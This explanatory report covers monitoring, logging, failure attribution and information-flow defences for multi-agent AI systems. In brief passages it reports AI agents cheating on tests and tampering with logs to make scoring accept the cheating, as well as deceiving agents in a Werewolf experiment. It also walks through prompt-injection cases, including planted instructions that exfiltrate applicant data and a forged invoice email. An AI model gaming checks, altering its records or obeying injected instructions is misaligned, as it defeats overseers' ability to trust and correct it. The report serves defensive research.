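Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models would produce identical errors in open-ended work, where there are many more ways to be wrong. But they don't measure deference, which is another problem. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues cite evidence that models move towards an apparent consensus even when it is wrong. They suggest hiding other agents' answers until each agent has given its own. Evidence from outside the group, such as the supplier's payment history in the invoice example, is even better.

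### What human reviewers can catch

People do not share a model's particular mistakes, but they can read very little of what agents do. Take an operator with 200 agents that each perform 30 actions an hour, which makes 6,000 actions in total. If reviewers read a random 1% of them, they read 60 an hour, or one a minute. When a failure produces n harmful actions, the chance that reviewers see at least one is

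1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an operator reads a random 1% of agents' actions, and 10 of those actions are harmful, the chance of reading at least one harmful action is about 10%. The chance reaches 50% at 69 harmful actions and 95% at 299. To have an even chance after only seven, the operator would need to read 10% of all actions, which would take ten times as many reviewers.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who reads a harmful action will recognise it. The payment to the fraudster matched the database, so a reviewer who sampled it would probably have approved it. To see the problem, the reviewer would have had to compare the email, the database change and the payment.

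Reviewers also get worse as the volume grows. Reid and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people over-trust automated outputs and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests for approval also cause fatigue, until approving becomes a reflex. Over time, reviewers may lose the skills needed to spot a mistake. None of this shows up in the approval figures, because an inattentive reviewer approves requests just as an attentive one does when nothing is wrong. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, describes human review as a common security measure that isn't always advisable.

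One remedy is to sort actions by risk. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle reversible, low-risk actions and send irreversible, novel or high-impact ones to people. Suppose 40 of the 6,000 hourly actions change a supplier's bank details or pay an account for the first time. Reviewers could read all 40, so a person would see both the fraudster's change of account and the first payment to the new account. Reviewers would still have time to sample 20 of the other 5,960 actions.

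However, that sample is now only about a third of 1%. If a failure occurred only in supposedly low-risk actions, it would take 207 harmful actions, rather than 69, before reviewers had an even chance of seeing one. How much sorting helps therefore depends on how accurate the risk categories are. Agents' own confidence would be a poor basis for assigning those categories, since language models often misstate how confident they are.

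Another remedy is for the operator to limit how many reviews each person handles, and to track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule an agent. When the load passes the limit, the operator slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. This sacrifices some of the speed that makes agents attractive, and a manager under pressure may be tempted to raise the limit instead. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or reverse its actions so that they can act on the problems they notice.

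An operator can test how well review works by slipping known bad actions into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 26 of 40 (65%) during normal work, but 36 of 40 (90%) when they have plenty of time. The workload then lowers the catch rate by roughly 25 percentage points. If reviewers see a random 1% of actions and catch 65% of the harmful ones they see, it would take 107 harmful actions to have an even chance of detecting at least one, compared with 69 if they caught every one they saw.

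Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate, with a margin of about 15 percentage points either way on the 65%. The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure someone thought to plant. For failures that spread over several agents, Reid and colleagues suggest a broader exercise in which reviewers reconstruct a finished job and explain what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. They also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need.

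### How much an operator can see in different settings

So far the operator has been able to inspect every agent, at least in principle. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, where one organisation controls all the agents. The operator can read every log and test the whole system before using it, so its main difficulties are that there is a lot of activity and that information is scattered across agents. But an operator can leave this setting without realising it. If a customer sends an AI agent to deal with the firm's service agent, the system now includes an agent that the firm cannot control or inspect.

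Under federated governance, agents from several organisations interact under common rules, for instance in an online marketplace. Each organisation can see its own agents but not the instructions or internal records of other organisations' agents. If a deal goes wrong, each side may have only part of the record, and the organisations may not be able to combine the parts unless they have agreed in advance on shared identities and logs.

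Some harms in this setting are invisible to every participant. For example, sellers' pricing agents may each learn that rivals follow both price cuts and price rises. Prices can then settle well above the competitive level without the agents communicating. Each seller would see its own agent making sensible decisions, and only the marketplace operator could see the pattern across all the agents.

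Failures discovered late are also harder to undo. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. Inside one firm, a manager might simply cancel the order. Between two companies, the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

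Organisations that pool what they know can detect some problems they would otherwise miss. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. The same approach could probably expose some failures among agents, but participants would have to agree to it before anything goes wrong.

The open internet has no common rules and no authority that can require agents to identify themselves. An operator may not know who runs the agent that theirs is dealing with, or even whether it is an agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Ten favourable reviews of a supplier's agent might therefore come from one person. An agent that cheats can return under a new name, which makes even a complete log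 of its earlier behaviour much less useful.

Mistakes are also harder to distinguish from attacks when nobody vouches for the other agent. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden deceivers. The deceiving agents won 70% of the games, whereas deceivers win about half the time among competent human players. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. This is sensible and protects the operator's own systems, but it does little to reveal a failure developing elsewhere.

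### Why agents may be easier to watch than people

Interaction between agents can expose errors as well as hide them. In Barrak's pipelines, later agents corrected about three in five of one planner's mistakes on exam questions, and Yang and colleagues stress that connecting agents does not always make a system less secure. Disagreement can also be a useful sign of error. In the Colombian law test, the majority vote was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one model was right in about nine-tenths of the cases where the vote failed. Sending disagreements to a person instead of letting the majority decide could have caught many of those errors, but it would also have raised false alarms whenever only a minority was wrong, and there could be many of these.

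Agents can also leave much fuller records than people, who settle many things in conversations that nobody writes down. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face intrusion, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people could hardly have investigated a conspiracy of 1,200 employees in the same time. But this investigation took place after the event, and records are much easier to search once someone knows there is something to find.

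Automated monitors can narrow that gap because they can read every action as it happens. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewing the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of the model cheating. However, in the earlier example of 6,000 actions an hour, a monitor that wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless actions would raise about 60 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy the reviewers completely.

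These advantages depend on records that agents cannot alter. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs to help make the test's scoring system accept their cheating.

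## Recording what agents do and tracing a failure to its source

When the real supplier complains, the invoice firm has to find out how its money reached a stranger. It can do that only if its software recorded the right details three weeks earlier.

### What a usable record holds

The record has to identify the agent behind each action. Each running copy needs its own identifier, along with the version of its model and instructions, because "the payment agent" is ambiguous if the firm runs several copies or has since rewritten their instructions. The record should also name the person or organisation the agent acted for. Reid and colleagues include standards for agent identity in the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

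The events to record are messages, tool calls with their inputs and results, memory reads and writes, and delegations with the permission each one granted. The record of a write should include the value it replaced, so that if an account number is changed to a false one, the firm can see what it was before. Without a record of reads, which are easy to leave out because they change nothing, nobody can tell which agents used the false number.

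Each event also needs a link to the earlier events it depended on. Timestamps are a poor substitute, because thousands of events may precede a payment and only a few of them affect it.

### How tracing software builds the record

Engineers already use distributed tracing to follow one request through many programs. Each operation produces a "span", which holds its start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it. The programs pass a shared trace identifier with each call, so software can later assemble the spans into a tree.

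OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for trace data, is extending them to AI agents. Its *Inside the LLM Call* shows a coding assistant's trace as a tree, with a span for the agent at the top and spans beneath it for each model call and tool use. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier, name, version and conversation. Wang (2026) explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions now also cover planning and memory operations. They can also carry a trace across the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

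These conventions are still unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August, so an operator should note which version its software follows.

In their April 2026 version, a call to an agent has no field for the person or body the agent acts for, so the invoice firm would have to add one. The tree shows which operation started which, but not which data each operation used. If a payment happens a month after a database change, the two will probably belong to separate traces. To connect them, the firm can store with each database entry the identifier of the event that wrote it.

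With these links, the record becomes a provenance graph, in which each event is a point with arrows to the events it depended on. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) notes that security analysts have long used such graphs to follow dependencies. It proposes Agent-BOM (BOM is short for "bill of materials"), which extends a static inventory of an agent's parts to cover what happens while the agent runs. If a tool turned out to be malicious, an operator could use both kinds of information to look up which agents had the tool and what they had done with it.

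### Tracing the false payment

Suppose the invoice firm had kept such a record. All five agents act for its accounts department, so the table leaves that field out.

| Event | Agent | What it did | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intake | Read an outside email with an invoice attached | – |
| 2 | Intake | Told the records agent that the supplier had a new account | 1 |
| 3 | Records | Replaced the account number in the database | 2 |
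| 4 | Checking | Read the account number on the invoice | 1 |
| 5 | Checking | Read the account number in the database | 3 |
| 6 | Checking | Reported that the numbers agreed | 4, 5 |
| 7 | Supervising | Gave the payment agent the task and permission to pay | 6 |
| 8 | Payment | Sent money to the account in the database | 3, 7 |

An investigator starts at event 8 and works backwards. The account number came from event 3, which leads through event 2 to the email. The permission came from event 7, which relied on the check in event 6. That check compared two numbers, and both came from the email, one directly and the other through the database.

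No single entry reveals this pattern, but a program could look for it. Whenever a check compares two values, the program would trace both back and raise an alarm if they came from the same outside source. It could do this before the money was sent. Following the arrows forwards from event 3 would show what else had used the false number and might need repair.

### Free-text and structured handoffs

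The trail was easy to follow because the software had recorded every link. The agents had less information, because the message in event 2 left out where the new account number came from. Yang and colleagues point out that even when every exchange in a system is valid, a summary or delegation can omit the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs.

A structured handoff reduces this risk by replacing free text with fixed fields. The intake agent's message might have fields for the supplier, the new account, the source of the claim and the person who confirmed it. An empty "confirmed by" field is hard to overlook, and ordinary code could reject the change because of it. In the earlier example of the flight to Sydney, a required field for the departure city would have made the chatbot ask for it. Agents with structured handoffs also did much better in Barrak's programming tests,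 although they had defined roles as well.

Fixed fields also make dependencies easier to recover. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reconstructing them from an existing log. Where the format determines a dependency, such as the one between a tool request and its result, conventional code can match the two. Where the dependency is looser, such as when a calculation uses a figure from an earlier message, a language model has to infer it and may be wrong.

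A form can still contain false information. If the intake agent wrongly writes "supplier" under "confirmed by", the records agent will receive a misleading message. It is safer to have the surrounding software fill in the sender and the source, and the model fill in only the parts that need judgement. A free-text field is still worth keeping for anything the form's designer did not foresee.

### Gaps in the record

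An investigation can fail because the record lacks the decisive event, because the event is recorded but hard to find, or because no single event was decisive. These problems need different remedies, since better analysis cannot recover a message missing from the record, and even with more logging, investigators would still have to decide how to divide responsibility between two agents.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how missing records affect the search for a failure's cause. The logs in Who&When, the best-known dataset for this problem, contain what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. The researchers examined 184 failed runs in the dataset and concluded that a developer could not reliably find the cause from the logs in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures from three other sets of runs with full inputs, outputs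 and configurations. An AI investigator that could search these records identified the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and configurations, those rates were 54% and 17%.

Many operators may record even less. By default, OpenTelemetry captures no prompt content or tool arguments, because they can contain sensitive data. The invoice firm's default record would show that the records agent had called its database tool, but not that it had changed an account number.

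Privacy is a good reason for that default, but the firm can record more and still protect privacy. It can keep identities and links for years, and hold the text in a separate store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. It can also replace account numbers with fingerprints calculated using a secret key, so that an investigator could see that two numbers matched without seeing either one. Without the key, someone could identify the account numbers by calculating a fingerprint for every possible number and comparing the results, because account numbers are short.

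Storage is another reason for gaps. An agent's software usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step. For the earlier operator with 200 agents and 6,000 actions an hour, storing every input in full takes about 10.5 terabytes a year if inputs average 200 kilobytes. If each action adds only 8 kilobytes of new text, storing each piece once and referring back to it reduces this to about 420 gigabytes.

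Some operators save money by keeping only a random sample of traces, which works poorly for tracing failures. If the forged email and a later payment are in separate traces and the operator keeps 10% of traces, it will have both only 1% of the time. Dropping bulky text while keeping every event and link would do less damage to an investigation.

The record can also miss actions that never pass the point where the operator collects data. Many companies route model calls through a gateway, a central program that logs and controls them. Wang, whose employer sells one, acknowledges that a gateway doesn't capture planning or tool use that happens locally.

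Finally, an agent or an attacker may tamper with the record. Agents tried to do so in the Hugging Face case, and Yang and colleagues list the telemetry service among the shared components that an attacker might control. Agents should therefore have no permission to edit or delete their logs, and the software around them should do the recording. Chen and colleagues used a program that intercepted each model request and response, so they did not have to modify the agents or rely on what the agents reported.

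Chaining the entries makes later changes detectable. The software stores a fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Someone who keeps a recent fingerprint on a separate system can then detect the change. Chaining can't reveal an event that was never logged or an entry that was false from the start.

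### Finding the decisive step

A complete record may contain hundreds of events, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Researchers call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether language models can do it. Its 184 labelled failures come from 127 multi-agent systems.

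Their definition of a decisive error rests on a hypothetical correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run with the action of agent i at step t corrected and later actions adjusted to follow from it. The error is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors qualify, the dataset's label marks the earliest one. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

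Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to GPT-4o in different ways. It was best at naming the agent responsible for a failure when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time worked best for naming the step responsible, with 14.2% accuracy. No single method achieved both of these often-quoted figures. On the shorter logs, reading everything at once found the right step about 13% of the time, which was worse than the 19% expected from random guessing. On logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy was close to zero for all the methods.

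Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on part of the dataset. On the longer logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. The scores on these longer logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 of them, so a single log would change a score by almost 4 percentage points. On the shorter logs, the best model found the right step 52% of the time.

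Methods that analyse the links between events have raised the scores further. The table compares DeFA using GLM-5.2 with giving the same model the whole log.

| Dataset | Model and method | Right agent | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | Deng and colleagues |
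| Who&When | GLM-5.2, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro (text) | GLM-5.2, whole log | 67.4% | 69.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro (text) | GLM-5.2, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |

One run shows how links between steps help locate an error. A web-browsing agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, an assistant compared it with another ranking at step 16, and the count of shared films at step 19 was wrong. DeFA connected the three steps and compared the retrieved table with the assistant's use of it. The table included *Demon Slayer*, which the assistant had missed, so the error lay in step 16.

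The 80% figure needs caution because researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro. Moving from the original dataset to this one raised the simple method's step accuracy from 18% to 70% with the same model, a bigger gain than DeFA achieved on either dataset. The 53% figure is more relevant to errors that agents make by themselves. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar 50% for a method that first filters out irrelevant steps. *ASCon* (2026) reports 64% for a model trained for this task, but on a different main test.

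The position of the error can also inflate scores. If decisive errors usually come early, a program that always picks an early step will score well without analysing the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures accuracy as the gain over a guess based on position alone. This comparison matters for systems such as *StepFinder* (2026), which outperforms language-model judges but favours early steps by design.

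Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the longer runs but the right step in only 7%. An operator who relied on the 60% figure might rewrite the correct agent's instructions to fix a problem that didn't cause the failure.

Part of the difficulty may be getting models to report what they have detected. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the shorter logs, while the model itself found it in at most 14% when asked. However, the classifier had to be trained on labelled failures, and operators can use one only with access to the model's internals.

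For now, these tools are best at narrowing a search. The labelled error lay within three steps of DeFA's answer in 72% of Who&When runs, so a person could often find it by reading the seven steps around that answer instead of the whole log. The tools also help find patterns across many failures. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often, though they were often wrong about individual runs.

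### Testing a suspected cause by replay

A dependency in the graph shows that one event used another, but not whether the earlier event changed the outcome. In the invoice record, the supervising agent's permission depends on the checking agent's report. But if the supervising agent approves every payment regardless of what is in the report, a different report would not have stopped the payment.

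Replay can test whether an event caused a failure. The operator restores the system to the moment before the event, changes the event, and reruns everything after it. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrections to a step, and the method attributes the failure to that step if at least one correction makes the run succeed.

That rule is too lenient when outcomes vary by chance. Suppose a run would succeed one time in ten if the operator repeated it unchanged. With ten proposed corrections, an irrelevant step would appear responsible about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

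*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) accounts for chance by repeating each test and comparing how often the harm occurs. The basic version keeps the steps before a chosen point, has the same model decide again at that point, and lets the run continue, without deliberately changing anything. Many repetitions may be necessary. If 5 of 20 replays end in harm, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is still about 11% to 47%.

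Repeating an early step also repeats every later decision, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. In one example, a planted instruction leads a customer-support agent to decide on a refund and then issue it. Blaming the step that issued the refund would miss the earlier decision to give it.

This version finds decisions that could easily have gone differently, but it can miss consistent mistakes. If the intake agent always leaves out the source of a claim, asking it again will change nothing. The firm would have to edit event 2 to mention the email and then see whether the records agent still changed the account. Shah's system also allows such edits.

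Replay has practical limits. The firm can't send real money again, so it needs a simulated bank that behaves like the real one. Shah used simulated tools and checked the method against artificial cases with known causes, but did not cover real tools with lasting effects. Models running on shared servers can also give different answers to identical inputs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, replay raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. *SIRCA* (2026) avoids these problems by testing changes against the recorded run, but this only predicts what would have happened, which is weaker evidence than a replay.

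### Harm with no single decisive step

Sometimes two steps cause harm only in combination. In the earlier example, the payment agent paid early, the records agent accepted shorter payment terms, and the firm ran short of cash. Suppose each agent would make the same choice 30% of the time if asked to decide again, and the shortage occurs only if both repeat their choices.

With both original choices in place, the shortage is certain. If both agents decide again, its probability falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the two choices together account for 91 percentage points. If only one agent decides again, the probability falls to 30%, so each choice tested separately appears to account for 70 points, and the two add up to 140.

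The Shapley value, a method from game theory, removes the double counting by averaging over the orders in which the original choices can be restored. Restoring either choice first raises the probability from 9% to 30%, or 21 points, and then restoring the other raises it from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. Each choice comes first in one of the two orders, so each is credited with the average, 45.5 points, for a total of 91. In an artificial case with the same total, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points. With many steps there are too many orders to try, so the program samples them.

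Most datasets still label each failure with one agent and one step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the same approach could cover several agents or a chain of causes. Experts also don't always agree on which label is right. Chen and colleagues' annotators had an initial agreement score of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

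The answer also depends on the rule for assigning blame. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error in the invoice fraud would be the intake agent's message, if mentioning the email there would have stopped the change of account. Chen and colleagues' rule assigns the failure to a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, which here could be the checking agent. Neither rule would assign blame to the firm's design of the check, which also needs to change.

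## Tracking data between agents and blocking forbidden flows

An investigator of the false payment could see that both account numbers came from the same email, but only three weeks after the money had gone. Software can use the same kind of provenance record to block a payment before it happens. It has to attach the important facts to the data and check them whenever an agent is about to act. This method is called information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning set out its mathematical basis in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

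### Labels and gates

A label is a mark on a piece of data that states how secret and how trustworthy the data is. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. When software produces a new value from several old ones, the result takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust of its inputs. For example, a summary that draws on a confidential contract and a stranger's email is both secret and untrusted:

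(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

The symbol ⊔ means combining two labels. A "lattice" is an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both, so software can combine labels automatically and always get the same result.

Labels can also list people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses labels to record who may read each document. If accounts, legal and sales may read one document, and accounts, legal and the auditor may read another, only accounts and legal may read a summary of both. A trust label can list everyone who might have written part of the data, and the label on a summary of two documents then includes everyone on either list.

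The remaining part is a gate, conventional code that checks the labels against a rule just before an action. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. Because the gate checks only labels, persuasive wording in an email does not affect the result.

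At the invoice firm, the labels would have developed as follows.

| Data | Where it came from | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Account number in the email | An outside sender | Untrusted |
| Message to the records agent | The email | Untrusted |
| New entry in the database | The message | Untrusted |
| Report that the numbers agree | The invoice and the new entry | Untrusted |
| Account number in the payment request | The new entry | Untrusted, so the gate blocks the payment |
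| Account number after confirmation | An employee's call to the supplier | Trusted, so the gate allows the payment |

The checking agent's report can no longer cause harm, because comparing two untrusted numbers can't produce a trusted one. The employee has to call a phone number the firm already had, since the fraudster may have put a false one in the email.

A gate that required every payment detail to be trusted would block all payments, because every invoice comes from outside and so the amount is untrusted too. The firm could instead require a trusted account number but accept an untrusted amount if it matches the firm's own order. Costa and colleagues similarly require a message's recipient, but not its text, to come from a trusted source.

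Secrecy labels control flows in the other direction, out of the firm. If a stranger asks which account the firm has on file for a supplier, the gate blocks the reply because the stranger is not allowed to read that number. The 2025 EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot also sent private data out. Either of the two basic rules could in principle have stopped it, because an untrusted email influenced the assistant and the data went to someone not allowed to read it.

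### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to a conventional program. A model's output may depend on anything it has read, so the cautious choice is to give the output the combined label of the whole conversation. If one message in ten is untrusted and the supervising agent reads twenty, the chance that its output still counts as trusted is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. That chance falls with each further message, so after a morning's work the gate would block almost everything the agent tried to do.

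CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) avoids this by splitting the agent between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. The surrounding software runs the program, stores the second model's answers as labelled variables and checks the rules before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with temporal logic, notes that an injected instruction can therefore only change the value of a variable.

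The fixed program and the labels protect against different attacks. If the forged email had told the agent to forward the firm's mailbox to a stranger, the program would have had no step for that. But the email only contained a false account number, and a program for paying invoices already has a step that pays the account it finds. In CaMeL, only a rule about that number's label would have stopped the fraud.

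FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns data that would lower the conversation's trust level, the software stores the data and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for instance to forward an email. It can also ask an isolated model a question about the contents and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. If the planner opens the variable itself, the conversation becomes untrusted and the gate blocks later actions that require trust.

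Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where attackers hide instructions in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, and none succeeded against FIDES with its gate on. Attacks also all failed against a simple agent that had labels and a gate but didn't hide data, while 21 succeeded against FIDES with its gate off. The security therefore comes from the gate, and hiding data is meant to let the agent keep working.

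The finding of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the gate on, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. The cases they set aside across all the systems included attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions. An operator might still consider such an attack harmful if it falsified a summary.

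The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack, with a simple average of the four environments.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no gate | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Simple agent with gate | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with gate | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

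The gate halved the simple agent's usefulness, and FIDES recovered only about 8 of the 42 points lost. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the simple agent grew to 16 points, because o1 was better at working with variables. Better models can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule is meant to prevent.

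Costa and colleagues also point to a less strict way of combining labels, which Siddiqui and colleagues developed in 2024. It identifies which inputs influenced an answer, generates the answer again from those inputs alone, and gives the new answer only their labels. Labels spread less this way, but the operator depends on an estimate of what influenced the model.

### How a label gets lost between agents

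Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three GPT-5.2 agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database, another sent emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator directed them both. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

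The database agent and the orchestrator followed their programs because neither planner saw the planted text. The orchestrator then put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats a request as trusted, so the messaging agent's planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The invoice firm's intake agent made a similar mistake when it passed an outsider's claim to the records agent as a plain statement.

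Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data. They assume only that some request can make one agent read such data and use it in an instruction to another.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can use but not read. The software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. Variables keep their labels when they move between agents.

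The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 combinations of task and attack for each of five models. To measure usefulness when there were no attacks, they used another benchmark, which has 112 usable tasks about managing industrial equipment. The losses are in percentage points relative to the same agents without CaMeL. The two strongest models are Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

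| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness lost, all five models | Usefulness lost, two strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 | 14.3 |

Most of the loss in task performance comes from CaMeL itself, and carrying labels between agents adds little to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. That looks too favourable given these losses. Tasks mostly failed because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data and couldn't add a step later if the data made one necessary. Stronger models lost less, probably because they are better at anticipating what they might find.

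The 0.2% figure may understate how vulnerable the handovers between agents are, because the attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents. An attacker who targeted the handovers would probably succeed more often. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested.

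Two limits matter for the invoice firm. The researchers ran all these tests without any rules about data, so they measured only whether an attacker could change an agent's plan. Without such rules, a false account number passed as a variable would have reached the bank. The proof that multi-CaMeL works covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes requests from one parent, but the firm's agents share a database. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to shared memory but leave that to future work.

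### Leaks in internal messages

Secret data can also spread too widely without leaving the system. A check of the final output would not detect this. The 2026 benchmark AgentLeak specifically measures leaks in the messages between agents. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an example hospital system in which four agents find patients who need screening and send them text messages. The agents talk in a group chat, so when one retrieves patients' names and phone numbers, all the others receive them. An agent that doesn't need the phone numbers therefore gets them, even if the text messages sent to patients are entirely proper.

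Maris requires these messages to have fixed fields, such as a patient's name or phone number. Before delivery, software checks each message against the operator's rules for each recipient, and can block it, mask some of its fields or just record a warning. In the hospital, the agent that contacts patients receives the phone numbers, while the supervisor and the epidemiologist agent receive the same message with the numbers masked.

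Rules in Maris can also refer to earlier events. One hospital rule allows text messages only if an agent has retrieved the patient data within the past hour, because older data may miss patients who have since opted out. The invoice firm could use a similar rule to block payment to a changed account unless an employee has recorded a confirmation after the change.

Without Maris, patient data reached a compromised epidemiologist agent in 80% of the hospital tasks when the agent only listened, and in 75% when it also tried to extract data with injected prompts. In a travel-booking system, a compromised hotel agent received details meant for the flight agent in every task. With Maris, these rates fell to zero and the agents still completed every task. Maris increased running time by about 5% on average.

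The low overhead is encouraging, but Cui and colleagues tested each system on only 20 tasks, and all the agents had narrow roles that suited fixed forms. Agents doing more open-ended work would need fields for free text. If an agent typed a phone number into such a field, a rule that masks the phone-number field would miss it.

Someone also has to write the rules in a formal language that few people know. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o translate two plain-English requirements into rules, ten times each. All 20 rules caught the violation they were meant to catch, but one also blocked permitted work because of misplaced quotation marks. Cui and colleagues recommend that a developer review such rules before use.

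### Tracking information that a model has reworded

A label has to stay with information even after all the original words have been replaced. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" is summarized twice and becomes "Improved login security". If Titan is a secret project, a filter that searches for its name will miss the second version. The marketing agent that puts it in a customer newsletter can't detect the problem either, because only the research department knows that Titan is secret.

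The Distributed Sentinel system places a small program beside each agent to handle its messages. When the research agent sends a message about Titan, its program attaches a signed token that identifies the source and its restrictions. The token stays with the information however agents reword it. Before the marketing agent emails a customer, its program queries the research department's program to check whether information from this source may go to outsiders. The reply is only yes or no, so the marketing department doesn't learn why the information is restricted.

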